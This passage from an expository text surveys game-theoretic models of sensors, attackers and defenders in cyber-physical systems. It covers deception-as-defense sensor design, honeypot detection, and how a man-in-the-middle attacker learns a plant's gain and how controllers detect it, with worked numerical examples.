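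The sensor in the table has a capacity of 2. It gains 1 when the controller mistakes a low reading for medium and loses 1 when the controller mistakes a medium reading for low, so it is willing to swap them. Vora and Kulkarni compare it with a sensor that loses 2.5 when the controller mistakes a medium reading for low. The controller can still recover only two of the three states from a single reading, but the capacity is 3.

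The controller does this by accepting only sequences with equal numbers of low, medium and high readings. As with the lawmaker's quotas, the sensor can then lie only by rearranging its readings, and here every rearrangement lowers its average payoff. About 5.6 trillion sequences of 30 readings are acceptable, and the 30th root of that number is 2.66. The root approaches 3 as the sequences get longer.

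In practice, a controller would have to deal with sequences that don't fit the quota. Vora and Kulkarni (2023), in *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, allow a probability of error that shrinks to zero as the sequences get longer. If the sensor's payoffs meet a certain condition, the controller need only accept sequences whose frequencies are closest to the known probabilities of the readings. It must accept enough sequences to cover nearly all the likely ones, but accepting too many gives the sensor more ways to lie and makes errors more common.

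### What the controller has to know about the sensor

All these results depend on what the controller knows about the sensor's aims. In the interval equilibria, the controller knows the bias exactly, and when the bias is private, it knows the distribution. Vora and Kulkarni assume that the controller knows the sensor's payoff for every mistake. If the sensor in their example preferred a low reading to be taken for high, the controller could no longer get it to report low readings honestly by treating "medium" as "high".

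Misjudging the sensor's bias does limited damage in the noisy linear equilibrium. If the controller expects a bias of b and the true bias is b′, the sensor adjusts its signal and the average estimate is off by (b′ − b)/2. A controller that expects an honest sensor but faces a bias of 1 has an expected loss of 0.75 instead of 0.5, which is still lower than if it ignored the signal.

If a control centre underestimates a household's bias, its voltage estimates can be worse than if it ignored the sensor. A control centre that expects a bias of 1 volt sets its lowest estimate at 221 volts. If the household wants the voltage to look 10 volts lower, the typical error is 7.9 volts, compared with 5.8 volts without the sensor.

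The controller's loss can also increase if it wrongly assumes that the sensor has committed to its rule. In the example with a private bias, the controller multiplies the signal by about 0.72. A sensor that can change its rule afterwards sends (θ + b)/0.72 and gets the estimate it wants. The controller's loss then rises from 0.276 to 1, the same as with no sensor. If the bias had a variance of 4, the same strategy would raise the loss to 4.

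The models of biased sensors also assume that the sensor favours a particular estimate, such as one 4 volts too low. An attacker may instead want the largest possible error. If the control centre allows any estimate from 224 to 236 volts, the attacker always picks the end of the range further from the truth. The typical error is then 11.4 volts, about twice what it would be if the control centre ignored the sensor.

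## When the defender chooses what the attacker learns

An attacker may take over the controller's role instead of hacking a sensor, reading the sensor's signals and sending its own inputs to the plant. The sensor is then the sender, and the attacker is the receiver. The attacker needs to know the plant's condition to steer it, so the defender can influence the attack by choosing what the sensor discloses.

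Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose designing sensors to control what an attacker learns. This helps when the attacker's and defender's aims are not completely opposed. An attacker who wants to drive the plant to a particular state may need some of the same inputs that the defender would choose. The sensor should disclose what the attacker needs for those inputs and hide the rest. If the aims were completely opposed, it would hide everything.

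The defender commits to a disclosure rule, and the attacker knows the rule. Sayin and Başar think this is realistic because sophisticated attackers will eventually learn how any widely used defence works.

### Finding the best signal

Suppose the water in a tank is x metres above its normal level. Whoever controls the pump chooses an input a, which changes the level to x + a at the next step. The operators want the new level to be t metres above normal, but an attacker wants it to be −t, so that the tank is low when it should be high. The numbers x and t are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Only the sensor has access to their values.

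Both sides want to cancel x, but they disagree about t. Sayin and Başar's method finds the best signal in five steps.

1. Write down what each side wants. With the state θ = (x, t), the defender wants the input F_Sθ = t − x, and the attacker wants F_Rθ = −t − x. Each side's loss is the squared distance between a and the input it wants.
2. Work out the attacker's best reply. The attacker uses Bayes' rule to turn the signal into an estimate θ̂ of the state, and then sends a = F_Rθ̂.
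3. Put this reply into the defender's expected loss. The result is Tr(VH) plus a constant, where H is the covariance matrix of the attacker's estimate, V = F_RᵀF_R − F_RᵀF_S − F_SᵀF_R, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.
4. Choose H to minimise this loss. The attacker can't learn more than the whole state, so H must satisfy Σ ⪰ H ⪰ 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the state. This is a semidefinite programme, like the one for a biased sensor in the previous section.
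5. Find a linear signal that produces the best H.

For the tank, V has −1 and 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its only negative eigenvalue is −1.24, so the sensor reveals only the corresponding combination, x − 0.24t. The table compares this signal with others. It also shows how an honest controller would do with the same signal, since the sensor can't detect who is controlling the pump.

| Sensor sends | Defender's loss, honest controller | Defender's loss, attacker |
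|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0 | 4 |
| x − t | 0 | 2 |
| x − 0.82t | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| x − 0.24t | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |

With full disclosure, the attacker brings the level to exactly −t. With the signal x − 0.24t, it mostly cancels x, as the operators would. The small amount of t in the signal even makes the attacker pump in slightly more water when the target is high, which is the opposite of what it wants. The attacker still uses the signal because its loss is 1.45 with it and 2 without it.

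The signal x − 0.82t is best if the defender thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack. *Secure Sensor Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Sayin and Başar, 2017) studies this case, in which the defender knows the probability of an attack and of each aim the attacker might have, and minimises the average loss. The attacker in the paper also tries to keep its inputs close to those of an honest controller to avoid detection.

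The last step of the method requires a Gaussian state. Sayin and Başar show that a linear signal, with noise added if necessary, can then produce any H that the constraints allow. This may not be possible with other distributions. For example, if the square of one quantity determines another, the two can be uncorrelated, but the sensor can't reveal the first without also revealing the second.

When an attack lasts for several steps, the attacker's inputs affect later readings. If the sensor uses a linear rule, the attacker can subtract the effect of its own past inputs, so it can't learn more by steering the plant differently. The method then finds the best linear rule, though a nonlinear rule might be better.

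### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives*, consider a defender who has a list of possible attackers but doesn't know how likely each one is. The list also includes the honest controller. The defender chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case cost, by solving

min_H max_ω [ξ_ω + Tr(Ξ_ωH)],

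where ω is the type of whoever controls the plant, and ξ_ω and Ξ_ω are a number and a matrix calculated from that type's aims. To solve this, the defender takes each type in turn and finds the H that minimises its cost, subject to the condition that no other type costs more. The defender then uses the H with the lowest cost among these solutions.

The best linear signal may now include deliberate noise. Revealing a quantity can reduce the damage from one type of attacker but increase it from another, and adding noise lets the sensor reveal the quantity partially. Sayin and Başar note that some nonlinear rule must do at least as well without noise.

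In the numerical example, the plant and its target each have two coordinates, and the operators want the plant to follow the target for ten steps. One attacker tries to make the first coordinate follow the negative of its target, another does this with the second coordinate, and a third with both. The table shows the defender's cost when the sensor measures everything perfectly.

| Sensor prepared for | No attack | Attack on first coordinate | Attack on second coordinate | Attack on both | Highest cost |
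|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 43 | 324 | 354 | 353 | 354 |
| Attack on first coordinate | 122 | 191 | 352 | 246 | 352 |
| Attack on both | 106 | 202 | 225 | 138 | 225 |
| All four cases | 81 | 199 | 199 | 167 | 199 |

The highest cost is 44% lower for a sensor designed for all four cases than for one designed for no attack. A sensor that disclosed everything would also have a cost of 43 if nobody attacked, but its costs under attack could differ from those in the first row. They do differ for the tank, where sending x − t is as good as full disclosure for an honest controller but safer against an attacker.

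Preparing a sensor for the wrong attack can help substantially or hardly at all, depending on which attack occurs. If a sensor is prepared only for an attack on the first coordinate and the attacker targets the second, the loss is 352, barely below the 354 for an unprepared sensor. If the attacker targets both coordinates, the same preparation reduces the loss from 353 to 246.

When there is no attack, the robust sensor also has nearly twice the loss of the unprepared one. Its average loss is lower only if the probability of an attack is above roughly 17% to 23%, depending on the attacker. If attacks are rarer, the worst-case rule is too cautious, and a defender who can estimate their probability should minimise the average loss instead.

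Sayin and Başar repeat the calculations for a sensor with noisy and incomplete measurements. The unprepared defender's cost under an attack on the second coordinate falls from 354 to 325, because the poor measurements also hinder the attacker. The robust sensor's highest cost rises from 199 to 210, because the defender has less control over what the attacker learns.

### When the attacker can detect deception

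Network defenders often set up honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any activity on them reveals an intruder. A defender can disguise honeypots as normal systems, or normal systems as honeypots. In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) study what happens when attackers can test for such disguises. One existing test times instructions that run more slowly on virtual machines, which defenders often use as honeypots.

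In their example, if the attacker attacks a normal system, the attacker gains 15 and the defender loses 10. If the attacker attacks a honeypot, the attacker loses 22 and the defender gains 5. If the attacker leaves a system alone, the attacker gets 0, and the defender gets 1 for a normal system and 0 for a honeypot.

If the attacker can't detect disguises, the defender's descriptions carry no information. The attacker attacks every system if more than 22/37 (about 59%) of them are normal, and otherwise attacks none.

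Now suppose the attacker has a detector that raises an alarm for 80% of false descriptions and 50% of true ones, and both sides know these rates. The attacker applies Bayes' rule after seeing the description and again after seeing whether there is an alarm.

If half the systems are normal and the defender describes every system as normal, the probability that a system is normal rises to 71% without an alarm and falls to 38% with one. The attacker therefore attacks only when there is no alarm. But then the defender can gain by describing some systems differently, so this isn't an equilibrium.

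*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) shows that this happens whenever the two kinds of system are mixed fairly evenly, which at the rates above means that between 48% and 70% of systems are normal. Both sides then randomise. The attacker believes a description if there is no alarm, and acts against it 77% of the time if there is one. The table gives the average payoffs per system.

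| Normal systems | Can the attacker detect disguises? | Normal systems attacked | Honeypots attacked | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | None | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | Yes | 62% | 38% | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| 60% | No | All | All | −4.0 | 0.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 62% | 38% | −2.7 | 2.2 |

When half the systems are normal, the detector hurts the defender because an attacker who would otherwise stay away now attacks. When 60% are normal, the detector helps both sides. The attacker would otherwise attack every system, but now spares many normal ones by mistake.

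The defender can still deter every attack by adding honeypots until fewer than 48% of systems are normal and describing every system as a honeypot. This lowers the defender's maximum payoff only from about 0.59 to 0.48.

Pawlick and colleagues also find that the type of detector affects how honest the defender is. When both kinds of mistake hurt the attacker equally, the defender's descriptions are mostly true if the detector catches most lies but raises many false alarms, and mostly false if it rarely raises false alarms but misses many lies. Their numerical results suggest that the attacker does best with a detector that is equally likely to miss a lie and to raise a false alarm.

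These models connect cheap talk, where an alarm would be meaningless, with verifiable disclosure, where the detector would be perfect. They assume that neither side can affect the probability of an alarm, as *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) states explicitly. In practice, an attacker could get a more accurate result by running a longer timing test, though Pawlick and Zhu suggest this might make the attacker easier to notice.

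### Should the defender keep its rule secret?

Li and Zhu (2023), in *On the Price of Transparency*, compare disclosure rules that the attacker knows with rules kept secret. They define the price of transparency as the defender's equilibrium payoff with a secret rule divided by the payoff with a public one.

When payoffs are positive, this ratio is never above 1. A sender who can commit never loses by making the rule public, because they could always announce the rule they would have used in secret. For the think tank that wanted the lawmaker to pass reform 2, the ratio is 0.6, because the best payoff was 1 with cheap talk and 5/3 with commitment. The ratio is exactly 1 in a class of highly competitive games that includes zero-sum games. In some games with quadratic payoffs, it can be arbitrarily close to 0.

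For the tank, the defender's loss is 0.76 with the best public rule and 2 with a secret one. A sensor that hadn't committed to a rule would choose its signal to bring the attacker's input as close as possible to t − x. The signal would therefore depend only on t − x, which is independent of the attacker's preferred input, −t − x, so the attacker would learn nothing useful and leave the pump alone.

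In this comparison, an attacker who can't see the rule still guesses it correctly in equilibrium. A defender may do better against an attacker who guesses wrong. For example, if the attacker believes every report, the sensor can report x correctly and reverse the sign of t. The attacker then brings the tank to exactly the level the operators want. But if the attacker discovers the reversal, it can reverse the sign again, and the defender's loss rises to 4, as with full disclosure. Sayin and Başar raise the same objection to an earlier proposal to encode sensor readings with a secret matrix, because the code gives no protection once an attacker learns it.

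In *Asymptotic Security of Control Systems by Covert Reaction*, Sasahara, Sarıtaş and Sandberg (2020) make the possible attacker the sender. The defender watches the sender's behaviour over many rounds, updates a belief about whether the sender is malicious, and reacts. An attacker that can see these reactions can work out how suspicious the defender has become and adjust its behaviour. Sasahara and colleagues prove that if the reactions are hidden, any reasonable strategy for a rational attacker converges to harmless behaviour. This is compatible with Li and Zhu's result, which is about whether a sender should reveal its reporting rule, not whether a receiver should reveal its belief.

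### If the attacker isn't perfectly rational

The equilibrium results assume that the attacker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the best reply. The experiments described earlier suggest that people often don't, and an attacker's mistakes can help or hurt the defender. An attacker who mistakes the signal x − 0.24t for the exact water level, and tries only to cancel it, reduces the defender's loss from 0.76 to 0.58. An attacker who ignores the signal and leaves the pump alone raises the loss to 2.

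Pawlick and Zhu point out that when the share of normal systems is just below the level at which attacks begin, a malicious attacker could depart from its best reply and do a lot of damage while losing little itself. In their example without detection, if the attacker attacked every system when just under 59% were normal, it would lose almost nothing, but the defender's payoff would fall from 0.59 to −3.9. At 50%, the attacker would lose 3.5 per system by doing the same. Choosing 50% lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.09, so leaving this margin seems sensible.

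A rational attacker with another source of information may be a bigger problem. If the tank's attacker already knows the target t, it can work out x exactly from the signal x − 0.24t, and the defender's loss rises from 0.76 to 4. Silence would be worse, with a loss of 5, because the attacker would still aim for −t but could no longer cancel x. Sayin and Başar leave the case of attackers with side information to future work.

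## A controller that knows the plant and an attacker that must learn it

The tank's attacker knew how the plant worked and lacked only its current readings. The attacker that Khojasteh and colleagues study has the opposite problem, since it sees all the signals but has to learn a in the plant's equation,

X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k,

where a is now the open-loop gain instead of an action. The disturbances W_k are independent Gaussian variables with a mean of 0 and a variance σ² that both sides know. Suppose X_k is the temperature of a furnace relative to its target. If a = 0.9 and nobody intervenes, a furnace that is 10 degrees too hot will on average be 9 degrees too hot at the next step.

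The controller already knows a from its long tuning. The attacker first observes for L steps without interfering and forms an estimate â. It then takes over the connection and sends the controller fake readings V_k, which follow the estimated plant:

V_{k+1} = âV_k + U_k + W̃_k.

Here W̃_k is simulated noise with the correct variance. The controller responds to the fake readings with its usual inputs.

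A cruder attacker would replay old readings. Engineers can detect this by adding a secret random signal, called a watermark, to the inputs and checking whether the readings respond to it. Watermarks don't work here because the attacker sees each input and includes its effect in the next fake reading, so the controller can detect the attack only if the attacker uses the wrong gain.

### How a wrong gain shows up as extra variance

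The controller's test compares the size of the unexplained changes in the readings with the size it expects from the disturbances.

1. From each new reading, the controller subtracts what it can predict. This leaves Y_{k+1} − aY_k − U_k, where Y_k is the reading it received. If the readings are genuine, the remainder is just W_k.
2. If the readings are fake, the remainder is W̃_k + (â − a)V_k.
3. The controller squares the remainders and averages them over T steps. The simulated noise W̃_k is independent of V_k, so the product of the two terms averages out to zero.
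4. As T grows, the average therefore approaches σ² + (â − a)²/β, where 1/β is the long-run average of V_k².

The controller raises the alarm if the average differs from σ² by more than a tolerance δ. In a long enough test, the attacker goes undetected if its error |â − a| is less than √(δβ). In one of Khojasteh and colleagues' examples, δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, so the attacker can be wrong by up to 0.33. An error of 0.2 adds 0.036 to the variance and goes undetected, while an error of 0.4 adds 0.145 and sets off the alarm.

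A smaller δ would catch better forgeries but cause more false alarms. With σ² = 1 and T = 800, the average of the squared disturbances has a standard deviation of 0.05. A tolerance of 0.1 is two standard deviations, so genuine readings fail the test about one time in twenty.

### How long the attacker has to watch

Khojasteh and colleagues calculate how well the attacker can do with least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. If the attacker subtracts the input U_k from the next reading, what remains is aX_k + W_k. Plotted against X_k, these values scatter around a line with slope a. The error in the estimated slope is

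â − a = ΣW_kX_k / ΣX_k²,

where both sums run over the learning period. For any rule by which the controller turns past readings into inputs, they prove that in a long test this attacker goes undetected with a probability of at least

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2).

The table works this out for δβ = 0.11.

| Learning steps L | Lower bound on the probability of going undetected |
|---|---|
| 8 | None (the formula gives −0.32) |
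| 14 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 0.97 |

The bound is uninformative until L reaches 14, but the controller may still be vulnerable before then. In a simulation with a similar tolerance, an attacker that had learned for 8 steps went undetected more often than one that replayed a recording of 20 steps.

With several sensors, *a* becomes a matrix and the controller compares covariance matrices instead of variances. The attacker can then learn the whole matrix only if it sees the plant move in enough different directions. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that a controller could protect itself by choosing inputs that leave some directions unexplored. Their lower bound for the matrix case assumes it doesn't.

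### A limit for every learning method

A better method than least squares might need less time, so Khojasteh and colleagues also derive an upper bound that covers every method. They assume that a is equally likely to be anywhere between −R and R. Let I be the mutual information between the gain and the signals seen during learning, which is the number of bits those signals reveal about a on average. Then the probability of going undetected is at most

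(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δβ)),

provided that √(δβ) is less than R. The denominator is roughly the number of bits the attacker needs to locate a accurately enough to pass the test. The bound comes from Fano's inequality, a general result about how often someone with limited information must guess wrong.

In their example, R = 0.9 and δβ = 0.11, so the denominator is only 1.44. Even if the signals revealed nothing, the bound would be 0.69, although an attacker that always guessed zero would pass only 37% of the time. Once the signals reveal 0.44 bits, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the attacker. The bound is more useful when the attacker starts out very uncertain. If a could be anywhere between −100 and 100 and the signals revealed 2 bits, the attacker would pass with probability at most 0.36.

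Mutual information is hard to calculate, so Khojasteh and colleagues replace it with something larger but simpler:

I ≤ (log₂e / 2σ²) · ΣE[(aX_k + U_k)²].

Someone who knew the gain a could predict the aX_k + U_k part of the next reading. If this part is small compared with the disturbances, the attacker can learn little about a from the readings.

However, this simpler bound applies only if the controller doesn't use a to calculate its inputs, because inputs that depend on a can reveal it. For example, the controller U_k = −aX_k makes the predictable part zero, so the formula would suggest that the attacker learns nothing. But the inputs are proportional to a, so an attacker that knows how the controller works can work out a from them.

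### Adding a signal to protect the plant

Khojasteh and colleagues propose that the controller add a privacy-enhancing signal Γ_k to its normal input. The signal is meant to make the gain harder for the attacker to learn, not to serve as a signature as a watermark does.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested random signals in a simulation with a = 1, σ² = 1, δ = 0.1 and T = 600. The controller used the input −aY_k alone, or added Gaussian noise of variance 9 or 16. Over 500 runs, the attacker succeeded more often the longer it learned, and less often the stronger the added noise. They conclude that the noise made the attacker's estimate worse.

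Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2021), in a sequel subtitled *Exploration, Detection, and Control Cost Trade-offs*, ran almost the same simulation with a gain of 1.1 and a test of 800 steps. They found the same pattern but explained it differently, arguing that the noise makes the fake readings larger and that an error in the gain is easier to see in larger readings.

The formula for the least-squares error supports the second explanation. The attacker sees the whole input, including the noise, and can subtract it. The noise moves the plant around more, which increases ΣX_k² and improves the estimate. Khojasteh and colleagues also warn elsewhere in their paper that strong noise can speed up some learning algorithms.

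The two effects can be calculated separately. When the input is −aY_k plus noise, the variance of the readings is about 1 plus the variance of the noise. The table shows the results for an attacker that has learned for 40 steps.

| Variance of the added noise | Variance of the readings | Typical error in â | Largest error that passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
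| 16 | 17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The noise makes the test stricter, but it also makes the attacker's estimate more accurate by the same factor. In each row, the typical error is half of what the test allows, so the attacker should succeed about equally often with or without the noise. The noise does make errors more visible, but on this calculation that can't explain the drop in the simulations.

Khojasteh and colleagues also show that an added signal lowers their upper bound if, on average, it cancels some of the predictable part of the next reading. One such signal subtracts a fixed fraction of that part. In simulations, it reduced the attacker's success but raised the control cost, measured by the average squared readings and inputs. However, the controller must know *a* to calculate this signal, so the upper bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

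### Learning time, detection time and energy

The variance test has a fixed tolerance, so an attacker whose error is small enough can pass it forever. Rangi and colleagues instead ask how long the controller needs to detect an attack if it can use any test. They let the probability of a wrong decision shrink with a small number ε, and find that the expected time to detection is about

ln(1/ε) / C, where C is the average of (â − a)²V_k² / 2σ².

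C is the average amount of evidence of an attack that each fake reading contributes. No test can be faster than this when ε is small, and a sequential probability ratio test achieves this speed. It keeps a running total of how much better the readings fit an attack than normal operation, and stops when the total is high or low enough.

Suppose σ² = 1 and the fake readings have an average square of 1. An error of 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the variance, so it passes the variance test with δ = 0.1 however long the test runs. With ε = 0.01, the sequential test would catch it in about 230 steps, because it also uses how the unexplained part of each reading depends on the previous reading. The bounds on going undetected in the variance test therefore apply to a controller that uses a fairly lenient test.

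Rangi and colleagues also show that if the attacker wants to remain undetected for an expected D steps, its learning time must grow at least in proportion to D/ln(1/ε), and that least squares achieves this rate. An attacker can thus remain undetected for longer by learning for longer, with the two times growing roughly in proportion.

The controller can buy faster detection with energy. To detect the attacker within D steps, Rangi and colleagues find, the average squared input must be at least about

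2σ² ln(1/ε) / ((â − a)²D),

provided that the controller pushes back strongly enough against the readings it receives. If the attacker's error is 0.1 and σ² = 1, detection within 100 steps at ε = 0.01 requires an average squared input of at least 9.2. The normal input −aY_k with a = 1 has an average square of about 1. And since the controller doesn't know when an attack will begin, it has to spend this energy all the time.

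A least-squares attacker's squared error is typically about σ²/ΣX_k², so the controller detects the attack once the sum of the squares of the fake readings reaches about 2 ln(1/ε) times the sum of the squares of the readings the attacker learned from. With ε = 0.01, that is about nine times as much. Constant noise raises both sums, so it shortens the time to detection only if the attacker has already finished learning. A controller would gain most by waiting to add noise until the attack begins, but it can't tell when that is.

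The same kind of calculation also helps a controller hide information. *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) considers an eavesdropper who wants to know when a system changed, for example because someone entered an apartment. The controller chooses its actions so that each observation carries little evidence of the change, which slows detection. If the eavesdropper also sees the actions, switching from one fixed rule to another would reveal the change, so the controller has to randomise or keep the same rule. Either can make control worse.

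### Paying for privacy in the control cost

Khojasteh and colleagues left open the problem of finding the best privacy-enhancing signal. In *Parameter Privacy versus Control Performance*, Ziemann and Sandberg (2020) solve a version of it by supplementing the usual control cost with a penalty for revealing the gain.

The penalty is based on Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the observed signals depend on the gain. An unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, has a variance of at least 1 divided by the Fisher information. When the attacker can see and subtract every input, the Fisher information from the readings is the expected value of ΣX_k² divided by σ². To limit it, the controller has to keep the plant's state close to zero or hide some of its inputs.

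Ziemann and Sandberg let the controller hide the plant's condition by injecting noise. They show that this problem is equivalent to a worst case in which the adversary knows all the other inputs and outputs. Noise that the adversary can't see works like a larger disturbance. In Khojasteh and colleagues' model, however, the attacker can subtract the added signal along with the rest of the input.

Among linear controllers with added noise, the best noise is Gaussian, and its covariance depends on the plant's state. The rest of the controller is the same as it would be without the penalty. Gaussian noise makes sense because it leaves the least Fisher information for a given variance.

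The earlier example shows why the amount of noise should vary. If the controller always added hidden noise with a variance of 9, the noise in each observation would have ten times the variance, but so would the readings, and the attacker's typical error would be the same as with no added noise. The attacker learns the most about the gain from readings far from zero, so the controller should add more noise after those readings and less after the others.

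Making the plant harder for an attacker to learn also makes control worse. *Preserving Privacy of Finite Impulse Response Systems* (2017), an earlier study of the same trade-off, looks for the noise that maximises an eavesdropper's error while limiting the loss of performance. It is best to add no noise if the limit is very strict, while a very loose limit allows so much noise that it drowns out the plant's output and makes the system practically useless.

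### Changing the plant, or misleading the attacker about it

A defender can also change the gain before the attacker has learned it. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) studies plants whose parameters vary over time in a way only the defender knows. A random number generator produces the sequence of parameter values from a secret starting value, which serves as a kind of key. The attacker may know every setting the plant can take, but not which one is in use.

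Changing the plant can make it harder to control, so Griffioen and colleagues also consider adding a system with changing parameters that responds to the plant but doesn't affect it. An attacker who disturbs the plant also disturbs the extra system, and then has to fake the readings from both. This doesn't degrade normal control, and it works even if the attacker knows the original plant perfectly. But it requires extra sensors and equipment, and the starting value must stay secret.

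In more recent work, the defender tries to make the attacker learn the wrong thing. In Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues' *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the attacker doesn't know the plant and uses data to learn the most damaging attack. The defender knows the plant and adds an input that misleads the attacker into choosing a less damaging one. Kim, Zhou and colleagues' *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) considers a defender who wants to corrupt an observer's conclusions without the observer noticing. Here the observer runs a statistical test, and the defender includes the test statistic in the cost function it minimises. In the paper's simulations, the deception went undetected with probability close to 1.

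Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared designed changes with random noise. They simulated a motor that switches on and off, and trained 30 neural networks to predict its speed. For each reading just after a switch, they calculated the small change that would most increase each network's error, and averaged these changes over all 30 networks. They then added the averaged changes to the recordings and trained 30 new networks on the altered recordings, to stand in for the attacker's.

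The new networks made larger errors than networks trained on recordings with equally strong random noise, and the difference grew with the size of the changes. Changing only the most influential quarter of the readings worked almost as well as changing all of them. The same changes could also mislead N4SID, a standard method that learns a plant's behaviour without neural networks.

These changes affect only the recordings, so they don't move the motor. Noise in the inputs would move it, which would give the attacker more to learn from. But a real controller that relied on altered readings would steer the motor wrongly, so Fernandes and colleagues intend the method only for decoys, where the readings don't control anything that matters.

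### When the controller has learned from experience

The controller can have an advantage without a model of the plant. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a controller that has learned by trial and error how much long-run reward each action brings, without ever estimating how the plant moves from one state to the next.

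The controller can still check whether its experience is consistent. The long-run value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the value of the condition that follows, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Fake readings from a wrong model of the plant break this equality. The controller averages the differences between the two sides for each combination of condition and action, and raises the alarm if the largest average is too big to be explained by errors in its own learned values.

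Rani and Franceschetti prove that the test works, given enough readings, if

Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄,

where ε̄ is an upper limit on the error in the controller's learned values, and Φ_min is the smallest difference that the attacker's errors cause for any combination of condition and action. They call this an information advantage. If the attacker interferes only a fraction ν of the time, Φ_min is multiplied by ν, so the controller needs more accurate values to detect it.

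The controller keeps this advantage only if its learning time grows in proportion to the attacker's, and no detection method can improve on that rate. Rani and Franceschetti tested this with a simulated random walk over 11 positions, running 1,000 trials for each pair of learning times. A straight line separated the pairs where the controller usually detected the attack from those where it usually didn't, as the theory predicts.

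The constant of proportionality could still be large. It depends on (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at the simulation's discount factor of 0.4 and about 400 times as large at 0.9, where the future counts for much more. A controller that plans far ahead may therefore need far more experience than the attacker before this test can protect it. A controller that starts with no more knowledge of the plant than the attacker does not have this lead.

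## How far the sender-receiver model fits the controller and the attacker

Khojasteh and colleagues also describe a case where neither the controller nor the attacker knows the open-loop gain *a*, which they consider more realistic than their main model. The controller then aims to learn *a* quickly while slowing the attacker's learning, and they suggest a privacy-enhancing signal that does both. The controller knows its normal input and the added signal separately, while the attacker sees only their sum. Khojasteh and colleagues call this "reminiscent of strategic information transfer".

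For the comparison, they cite *Privacy Constrained Information Processing* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2015), which uses "strategic information transfer" as a name for Crawford and Sobel's model and then changes the model in two ways. The sender commits to a rule and knows two related quantities, x and z. Both sides want the receiver to estimate x accurately, but the sender also wants to hide z from an inspector who can see the receiver's estimate. For example, a household might want its supplier to know how much electricity it uses, but not when people are at home.

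Suppose x and z each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The table compares four messages.

| Message | Receiver's error about x | Inspector's uncertainty about z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.75 |
| x plus independent noise | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| x − 0.21z | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| x − 0.5z | 0.25 | 1 |

Subtracting some of z protects z as well as adding noise does, with a fifteenth of the error. Akyol and colleagues prove that adding independent noise is never the best way to protect z.

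Like the controller, this sender combines two things and reveals only the result. But the sender uses z to compute its message, whereas the ignorant controller doesn't use the gain *a* to compute its input. The attacker learns *a* from the plant's response, which depends on the total input and not on the separate values of its two parts. Suppose a furnace is 10 degrees too hot, the normal input is −8 and the added signal is +3, for a total of −5. If the next reading is 4.2 degrees too hot, the attacker subtracts −5 to get 9.2, then divides by 10 to estimate *a* as 0.92. The controller makes the same calculation, and knowing the two parts of the input doesn't improve its estimate.

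So if the two start with the same beliefs about *a* and see the same signals, their beliefs will always match. An attacker that forges readings from this shared estimate would pass the controller's test easily. The forgeries would even fit the controller's model slightly better than genuine readings, since the real plant doesn't follow the estimate exactly. The controller needs some other advantage, such as a longer record or inputs the attacker can't see.

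Khojasteh and colleagues add that an undetected attack also disrupts the controller's learning. If the controller sees 50 genuine readings with a gain of 0.9 and then 150 forged ones of similar size with a gain of 0.8, it will estimate the gain at about 0.825.

### The two situations side by side

A controller that doesn't know *a* has no hidden fact to reveal, so it can't be a sender in the usual sense. The controller that knows *a* is a better candidate.

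| | Adviser and client | Controller and attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | What the project deserves | The open-loop gain *a* |
| Who knows it | The adviser | The controller |
| What carries the information | A message | The inputs and the plant's response |
| Cost of the signal | None | Energy and worse control |
| Shared interests | Considerable if the bias is small | Almost none |
| Can the informed party stay silent? | Yes | No |
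| Who the signal is for | The client | The plant, while the attacker eavesdrops |

In both cases, one side has private knowledge and the other draws conclusions from that side's actions. The conclusions the attacker can draw depend on the controller's rule, just as the meaning of a message depends on when the adviser would send it. For example, the input −*a*X_k reveals *a* only to an attacker that knows the rule.

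An adviser can reveal nothing by saying the same thing in every state, but a controller that does nothing reveals more than one that cancels each deviation, provided the attacker doesn't know the controller's rule. If the gain is 0.9 and the disturbances have a variance of 1, doing nothing gives the readings a variance of about 5.3, and the attacker's typical error after 40 steps is about 0.07. If the controller cancels each deviation, the variance is 1 and the error is 0.16.

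The controller also has no reason to want the attacker to understand it. Because their interests are so opposed, cheap talk would convey nothing. The attacker still learns because the controller has to act and the plant responds.

### When using knowledge gives it away

The repeated games of Aumann and Maschler fit this situation better. In these games, two players with opposed interests play the same game many times, and each sees what the other does, but only one knows which game it is. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains the theory with examples. We can tell the main one as a story about a poacher and a warden.

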